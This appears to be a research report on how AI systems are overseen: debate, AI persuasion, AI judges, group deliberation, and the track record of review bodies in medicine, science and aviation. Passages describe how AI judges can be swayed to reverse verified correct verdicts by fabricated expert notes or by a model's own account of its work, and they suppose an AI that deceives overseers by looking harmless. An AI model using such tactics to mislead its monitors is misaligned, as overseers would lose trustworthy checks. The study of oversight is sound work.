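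Researchers also disagree about which baseline debate should have to beat. An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half of the time is easy to beat, since anyone who trusts it completely scores 50%. An adviser that chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than people who simply consulted a modern model that chose its own answers. Comparing debate with this second kind of adviser is fairer for everyday questions, but less convincing for a system that might deceive its overseers, because such a system could be right on nearly everything and wrong on the one question that matters.

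### What AI persuasion means for a panel

An AI system that answers an overseer's questions may also change the overseer's mind for bad reasons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current systems are. The team, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran 18,978 text conversations, and in most of them an AI system or a human tried to change someone's view of a UK policy.

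The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved people 8.3 points further towards the policy than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

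The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the other side had lied or made things up.

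A panel questioning an AI system should therefore put little weight on how much its members feel they have learned. Keeping answers short and allowing time to check each claim before the next question is an easy precaution. It doesn't remove the risk, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a trained debater.

The study doesn't show that an AI system could persuade a panel to dismiss solid evidence that the system is dangerous. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and the topics were mostly policy choices on which reasonable people differ. The people it persuaded were paid survey participants who each chatted with it alone. Unlike members of citizen panels, they couldn't call another witness or discuss the answers with others.

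Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection to a panel that votes on the same day it hears from the system.

### Whether AI judges do better

An AI judge can read far more than a person can, and developers increasingly use one model to grade another's work. But AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't significantly help.

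Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether AI judges keep a verdict they have checked themselves. The judges received the full record of an AI agent's work and tools to run code and inspect files. The researchers then added a sentence claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this claim led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required but still marked the work as failed.

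In most of the Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then gave way. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five task sets, the notes were more effective at getting good work rejected than at getting bad work approved.

Some deference is reasonable, because an expert's review is normally evidence and the judge had no way of knowing that the researchers had made it up. But the review should count for little once the judge has checked the database itself. Since the note always contradicted the judge, it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong. This makes it possible to see how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 distinguished good notes from bad ones:

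| Instructions to the judge | Followed a wrong note | Followed a correct note |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 18% | 30% |
| Do not defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |

Telling the judge not to defer gave the best protection, but it also made the judge ignore most of the correct notes. The signal-detection measure of separation between correct and wrong notes was about 0.4 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. The instruction mainly shifted the judge's criterion, so that the judge was harder to sway in either direction, and did little to help the judge tell correct notes from wrong ones.

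A model's description of its own work can shift the criterion too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI judges to check restaurant recommendations against requirements such as price and service. Each judge assessed every recommendation four times, with the same customer reviews each time. Only the record of how the assistant had reached its choice varied, from no record to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have checked every requirement.

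The judges caught at least 99% of bad recommendations whether or not they saw a record, and however long it was. But they wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations with no record and 60% with a detailed one. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good recommendations from bad, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while their criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, on a scale where 0 is neutral and lower numbers mean more rejections.

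The judges differed widely: with the longest record, a Qwen model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while those of two Claude Opus models rose by 8 and 11 percentage points. The Qwen model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected good work as when it correctly accepted it, so its confidence could not be used to spot these errors. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name cut its false-alarm rate at the longest record to 65%, so part of the problem was that the model could not match reviews to restaurants.

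The experiment used 19 simple tasks, and the review that exposed each error was always on the screen. It therefore can't show whether a polished record would help a model hide an error that is hard to find, which overseers have more reason to fear. It does show that someone can change an AI judge's verdict, without changing the evidence, by choosing how much of the model's own account the judge sees. Anyone who relies on such a judge, including investigators who use AI agents to search a company's records, can measure this effect by giving it work already known to be good or bad, with and without the model's account.

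## What discussion does to a group's judgement

A confident answer or a polished record can sway a single judge, so organisations often give difficult cases to a review body, a group that examines and discusses evidence, then issues a joint verdict or advice. Pooling several people's judgements usually improves accuracy. Discussion beforehand can improve it further or undo the gain.

### The jury theorem and shared evidence

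The mathematical case for groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who published it in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its two assumptions: the members' votes are independent, and each member has the same chance *p* of being right. If *p* is above 50%, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be. For an odd number of members *n*,

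P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*,*k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Suppose nine members are each right 60% of the time. The chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 25.1%, 25.1%, 16.1%, 6.0% and 1.0%, so the majority is right about 73% of the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and adding members makes it worse. A panel facing a model that has learned to look harmless could easily be in that position.

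Independence is the harder assumption to meet. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but members who rely on the same evidence still tend to be wrong in the same cases. Suppose a panel judges each model from its developer's report. In 80% of cases the report is sound, and each member is right 70% of the time. In the other 20% the report is misleading, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each member is right 60% of the time.

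| Members | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, one shared report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The shared report makes little difference to a panel of nine, but even a huge panel can't be right more than 80% of the time, because it gets the answer wrong whenever the report is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between having independent votes and having reliable voters. Among cases with the same misleading evidence, the votes may well be independent, but each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

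Shared evidence does more damage when a panel averages numerical estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If every member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent members has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

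*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine members and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 9/5, or 1.8. With ninety members it is 1.98, and it stays below 2 however large the panel is. A panel of nine that has read only the developer's risk report could therefore be worth less than two people who had each investigated the model separately. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the correlation is probably substantial when a panel relies on one main source.

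Giving members different evidence helps. Suppose three of the nine read the developer's report, three run their own tests and three interview staff, and errors correlate at 0.5 only within each trio. The panel is then worth 4.5 independent reviewers instead of 1.8. But if the panel has to reach a joint verdict through discussion, its members also need to tell each other what they found.

### Facts that only one member knows

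People are surprisingly bad at pooling what they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students read about three invented candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each, while all three had the same number of bad points. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and each read a different two, so the group as a whole still knew all eight.

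Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose information was divided among members. One version of the experiment made candidate B look best to most members, and the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. The researchers had warned all the students that other members of their group might have different information.

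Stasser and Titus attribute the result to which facts members mention in discussion. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In an AI review, a benchmark score that everyone has read is likely to get more attention than odd behaviour that only one tester noticed.

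Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 experiments of this kind in 2012. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that their meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.56 between how many of the members' unique facts a group mentioned and how good its decision was. The correlation with the share of the discussion spent on such facts was only 0.25, so covering all the unique facts seems to matter more than discussing them at length. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that three-person groups talked more about facts everyone knew, but that only the discussion of unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions.

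These failures can happen even when nobody has a hidden agenda. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which members wanted the same thing and could earn money for choosing well, yet most groups picked the worse option, mainly because of memory errors. When someone misremembered a shared fact, others usually corrected it, but nobody else could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had read. Letting panel members keep their notes and source documents might prevent some of these errors.

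A group can choose wrongly even after sharing every fact, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they already have. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly after a complete exchange. They also report an experiment in which 40% of the groups that shared facts before preferences found the best option, compared with 7% of those that started with preferences. A chair who opens by asking each member whether the model is safe may therefore make the group more likely to reach the wrong answer.

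Other remedies had mixed results in the experiments that Nicholson and colleagues review. Groups shared more information and made better decisions when they had to rank all the options, when they knew who had which information, and when some members sincerely disagreed. Telling members to argue for assigned options brought out more unshared facts but did not improve decisions. Making the group answerable to an outside audience improved neither sharing nor decisions. Kunda found that individuals reason more carefully when they expect to justify themselves, but careful reasoning alone doesn't give them facts that their colleagues haven't mentioned.

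Nicholson and colleagues' own remedy resembles a "premortem". Groups imagine that their decision has turned out badly, work out why and consider what to change. In a hiring task, this improved both the exchange of information and the decision. A panel reviewing an AI release could do the same before approving it.

### Groups that start out in agreement

Discussion can also make a group more confident in a view that most members shared from the start. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Psychologists call this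 shift towards the extremes group polarisation.

The shift can be justified. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven arguments for one option and four for the other, all equally strong. Three people each know all four arguments for the second option but only five of the seven for the first. Each person starts with a balance of 5 to 4 and, if they all share what they know, rightly ends at 7 to 4.

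This works only if the arguments raised are a fair sample of those that exist. A safety team whose members all think a model is harmless can usually offer each other plenty of reasons to think so, whether or not it is. In Colorado, the two cities moved in opposite directions, so to the extent that their disagreements were factual, at least one city must have moved further from the truth.

Groups can also shift without starting from a common political view. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members in total, and compared each jury's award with what its members had favoured before discussion. The juries consistently awarded more money than their median member had wanted. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman suggest that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive. When juries rated on a scale how severe the punishment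 should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade also found that discussion made the dollar awards more erratic, so it added noise as well as bias relative to the members' own views. Estimates of catastrophic risk may have the same problem because they, like dollar awards, can differ by factors of a thousand and have few natural reference points. This is only an analogy, and with risk the more persuasive arguments could favour either higher or lower estimates.

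### When people correct each other

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have the best-known explanation of why discussion should work. Their paper *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) argues that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and deciding when to be persuaded. People are therefore lazy and one-sided when they defend their own opinions but more demanding when they judge someone else's reasons. In 2016 Mercier and other colleagues tested this by showing people their own earlier arguments as if they came from another participant. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments, and they rejected bad ones more often than good ones.

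If Mercier and Sperber are right, a group can catch errors that its members would miss alone, provided somebody disagrees. The Colorado groups had few dissenters. A safety team that hires people with similar views and works towards the same launch may also have few.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) got much better results from groups of strangers. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, took one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and answered all eight again on their own.

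The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's original answers. A second chance to think doesn't explain the gain, because average answers to the questions that groups hadn't discussed improved by less than 3%. In a laboratory repeat of the experiment, the average from four groups of five was again more accurate than the average of the whole crowd.

A single group's agreed answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses. Discussion made judgements more alike within each group but pushed different groups further apart, as it did with the juries. Averaging the groups' agreed answers cancelled much of that divergence and kept the benefit of discussion, because those answers were less biased than the averages of members' guesses. For an important AI decision, four separate panels of five may therefore be better than one panel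 of twenty.

However, the evidence for this comes from easy conditions. The participants in Buenos Aires had no stake in the height of the Eiffel Tower, and many people know something that helps them estimate it, such as the height of a tall building nearby. The main comparison also used only the 280 groups with complete answer sheets.

Discussion did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues on debates between AI systems. Some participants read a debate, judged the claim and then met in small groups with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. They were right 63% of the time before they met and 62% afterwards. Counting their votes without discussion, weighted by each member's confidence, gave 65%. This method only combines existing answers differently, so the small difference deserves little weight.

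Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI judges, some of which they had primed with false beliefs. When three copies of one model had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When they didn't have to agree, a lone correct judge switched its answer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone incorrect judge. Copies of a single model provide little of the disagreement that makes discussion useful. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

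Deliberative polls are designed to include disagreement. The political scientist James Fishkin pioneered the format. In Sunstein's (2005) description, people discuss public issues together and give their judgements only at the end. Organisers usually draw a random sample of the public, hand out a briefing with arguments from several sides, and assign moderators to small mixed groups. Participants can question experts who disagree with each other. Each person then fills in a private questionnaire, so no group has to reach a verdict. After a 2019 event with about 500 American voters, Fishkin and his colleagues reported that Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

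That is the opposite of what happened in Colorado. The mixed groups are an obvious explanation, but the briefing, the moderators and the private questionnaire could all have contributed. Comparing two events can't show how much each factor mattered.

| Experiment | Where members started | Could the group recognise a better answer? | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus, divided facts | Misled in similar ways | Only by collecting scattered facts | Reinforced the mistake |
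| Schkade and colleagues, Colorado | Similar political views | Often no agreed right answer | Made views more extreme |
| Schkade and colleagues, juries | Varied views on the award | No agreed right amount | Raised awards and made them more erratic |
| Navajas and colleagues | Varied guesses | Partly, from related knowledge | Reduced error across several groups |
| Carro and colleagues, human groups | Same debate, varied conclusions | Only from the debate they had read | No improvement |

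Discussion seems to help most when members make different mistakes and someone with a better answer can give a reason that the others recognise as sound. An AI panel meets those conditions when it asks whether a test measures what the developer claims, because one member can point out a flaw and the rest can check it. The question of whether a model will lead to more biological attacks is closer to the jury's problem, because members can exchange reasons for hours without being able to show that an estimate is too high.

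### Delphi and IDEA

Structured procedures are meant to let experts exchange reasons with less pressure to agree. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the oldest of them, Delphi, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, early in the Cold War. Experts answer separately and then revise their answers, as they did for some of the estimates of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A coordinator keeps the answers anonymous, often passes on the reasons behind them, and takes the average or median once the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate.

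Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate first answers in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. These counts favour Delphi but don't show how large the gains were, and many of the studies used students answering general-knowledge questions.

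IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", allows more conversation. Each expert first researches the question, then privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and the probability that the range contains the truth. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion about why they differ. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these without asking the group to agree.

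Suppose three reviewers estimate the chance that attackers will break a model's safeguards within a month. Their first answers are 5%, 10% and 40%, an average of 18%. In the discussion, the third reviewer explains that a similar safeguard failed last year, which the others hadn't known. They raise their estimates to 25% and 30%, and the average becomes 32%. If the reviewers had seen only each other's numbers, the third might have moved towards the other two, and the most useful fact would have had less influence.

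In a study of IDEA published in 2018, Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, which predicted 14 events and measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and the estimates improved in the second round. Part of that improvement came from clarifying ambiguous questions, which would also have helped with Anthropic's staff survey.

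Neither procedure can make up for missing evidence. If every expert has read the same misleading report, anonymous rounds will summarise their shared mistake more neatly but won't correct it. The reef predictions also had answers that the researchers could check. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where most of the important answers would not be known for decades, months of structured argument hardly changed either side's view.

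### Public deliberations on AI

AI companies have used public panels mainly to learn how people want their products to behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults helped write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and can add their own but can't reply to each other. After seeing sample statements, the participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

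The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as good as the other at language and mathematics. However, researchers ran those tests, and the participants did not assess either model. The participants voted without talking to each other, so the project is closer to one of Condorcet's juries than to a deliberation.

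Meta used a format much closer to Fishkin's. With Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, it held a forum in 2023 for 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They received briefing materials with arguments for and against proposals, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. Majorities accepted chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations or behave in a human-like way, as long as users know about it. A forum on AI agents followed in 2024, with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced another forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

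None of these projects asked the public to test a factual safety claim, such as whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a citizen panel would judge one. Adding more people to a panel would help less if they all relied on the same briefing, because they could make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,545 people in Meta's forum would provide about as much information on a factual question as ten independent people.

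For a question of values, the size and variety of the sample matter more, because the aim is to find out what the public would accept once it understands the choice. A citizen panel could, for instance, say how many safe models it would delay to stop one dangerous one. Overseers need that answer before they can set a criterion, but Anthropic's project and Meta's forums concentrated instead on how chatbots and agents should treat their users.

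## How expert review bodies have performed in medicine, science and aviation

Review bodies in medicine, science and aviation have long track records, and researchers have measured parts of those records. No body that reviews AI systems has judged enough of them to have a track record.

### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In difficult cases it can consult an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. The members hear from the company and the agency, usually in public, and usually vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

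*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action eventually matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases (88%). The agency approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported and 20 of the 60 that they had opposed.

Some of that agreement is to be expected, because the FDA approved 162 of those 207 new drugs. A committee that always voted yes would have matched the agency 78% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show who influenced whom. Daval and colleagues note that the advice may persuade the FDA, that members may anticipate what the agency already planned to do, or that the agency may arrange the committee to get the answer it wants.

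There is a little evidence against the last possibility. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members. If the FDA were choosing temporary members for their views, they should have sided with it more often than permanent members did. Their recommendations matched the FDA's decisions at 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could be chance.

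Studies seem to disagree about whether the committees or the FDA are more cautious, mostly because they followed cases for different lengths of time. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) followed each case for only a year. It found that the FDA went against its committees 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, and was the stricter side in three-quarters of those cases. In the newer data, the FDA was usually the more lenient side. But one year after the vote, it had not yet approved 22 new drugs that committees had supported and had approved eight that they had opposed, so it was the stricter side in 73% of disagreements, almost the same share as in the older study. It approved many more drugs in later years, sometimes after new evidence emerged.

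Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive committee vote and 700 days after a negative one. But these studies compare votes with the agency's decisions, not with patients' outcomes, so they can't show how often the committees were right.

The FDA also decides whether to call a committee. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Cost may explain some of the decline, but this discretion also allows the agency to avoid an unwelcome vote.

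### Members with ties to drug companies

Many committee members have also worked for drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The odds ratios below compare members with financial ties to members without them. The last column converts the ratios into probabilities, assuming, for illustration, that a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting for the drug.

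| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the company's favour | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company applying | 1.49 | 69% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Advisory board seat, for that company alone | 4.97 | 88% |

Perhaps people who work for several firms depend less on any one of them. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) also reports that members who had received fees from both the applicant and its competitors were less likely to favour the applicant than members without ties. However, the published *p*-values imply that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is only about one standard error. The study is therefore stronger evidence that exclusive ties are associated with favourable votes than that multiple ties are harmless. It also can't show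 that the money caused the votes, since companies may hire experts who already favour their drugs.

These leanings don't often change a committee's verdict. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, covers meetings from 2001 to 2004. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have reversed any result. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, however, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

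Such ties can become rarer. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* found that members with a conflict cast 32% of the committee's votes in the late 1990s and about 10% in 2016–2020.

Non-expert members can have less visible ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the donors included the maker of the drug under review. They did not test whether these members voted differently. Anyone choosing citizens for an AI panel would have to check the funding of any advocacy groups they belong to as well as their own income.

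### The aducanumab approval

Aducanumab is an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials of it in March 2019, after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Later analysis appeared to show a benefit in one trial but not the other.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over the following year. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it into the company's section. The House staff concluded that the document underplayed disagreement inside the FDA, whose statisticians had doubts about the data. An internal FDA review found that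 the contacts before the committee's meeting were appropriate overall, but that the joint document was inappropriate given the disagreement within the agency.

Despite the slanted document, no committee member voted in November 2020 to treat the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted against and one was uncertain. Members also accused the FDA of bias in how it presented the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

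In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval, which requires evidence that a drug changes a biological marker and that the change is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was amyloid plaque in the brain, which aducanumab reduces. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months. It turned to accelerated approval after an internal expert council also responded unfavourably, and spent three weeks considering it.

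Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He argued that patients had a great unmet need, that accelerated approval exists for cases where some uncertainty remains, and that Biogen would have to carry out a further study. How much uncertainty dying patients should be allowed to accept is partly a question of values, and his answer is defensible. But whether removing plaque slows the disease is a factual question. Dunn acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval, so the FDA ultimately relied on an argument its outside experts had not assessed.

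Aaron Kesselheim, who had voted against the drug, resigned from the committee after the approval, as Common Dreams reported. He later co-wrote the study of FDA votes by Daval and colleagues. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the follow-up trial before it could settle who was right.

### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS is one of the main conferences in machine learning. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. The reviewers were unpaid and did not know who had written the papers. In 2021 they did not know about the experiment either.

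| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The figures come from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The disagreement rate looks modest because the committees rejected most papers and often agreed on those rejections. The 2021 rate also includes, as agreements, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Excluding them would raise the rate to 26.6%.

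*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits each reviewer's score from 2014 into three parts: the quality that all reviewers recognised, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion 1.27, so once the organisers had corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

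Comparing two committees in this way can measure noise but not bias. Suppose each committee's score is the paper's true quality *q*, plus a bias *b* that both committees share, plus a random error of its own. The difference between their scores is

(*q* + *b* + *e₁*) − (*q* + *b* + *e₂*) = *e₁* − *e₂*

Comparing the committees cannot reveal a bias they share, however large, so even perfect agreement would not show that they had chosen well. Disagreement does set a minimum error rate, because when two committees give opposite answers to a question with a right answer, one must be wrong. A 23% disagreement rate would mean that committees are wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average, and the true figure could be far higher.

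Cortes and Lawrence tested the accuracy of reviewers' scores by checking how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. I would not rely heavily on this result, because citations are a poor measure of quality and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which weakens any correlation among them.

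The committees did worst when they had to pick out a few unusual papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, and again only three overlapped. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random. Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers were unsure what to flag, and clearer instructions might have helped. Experts who check AI models for the rare dangerous one have a similar task.

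A second committee was still useful, because some disagreements arose when one committee found a faulty proof or flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them. But few committee leaders changed their minds when the organisers showed them the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses they said the paper could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they said the other committee was right.

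### One study sent to many ethics boards

Research ethics boards decide whether a study involving people may go ahead. American hospitals have often had their own boards, so researchers working at many sites have had to submit the same plan to each one. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described doing this at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for a study that only observed ordinary care. One board exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days.

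These boards had the power to refuse and applied similar federal rules, but like AI overseers, they rarely learned whether a refusal was right. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz ran a more demanding test by sending deliberately flawed plans to boards at major universities. The 22 boards that took part applied ethical and scientific standards inconsistently. Planted flaws are valuable because reviewers' decisions can be checked against a known right answer, which repeated submission alone doesn't allow.

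### Safety certification in aviation and spaceflight

AI developers borrowed the safety case from older industries, but they may have left out much of what made it work there. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers there start the safety case at the design stage and keep revising it until they retire the system. In their safety cases, AI developers mostly argue, after training, that tests have found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during testing. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion without properly examining it.

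The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year and a half old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed key dangers. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left many hazards open or unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

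The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX had a more basic problem with independence. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had at times felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

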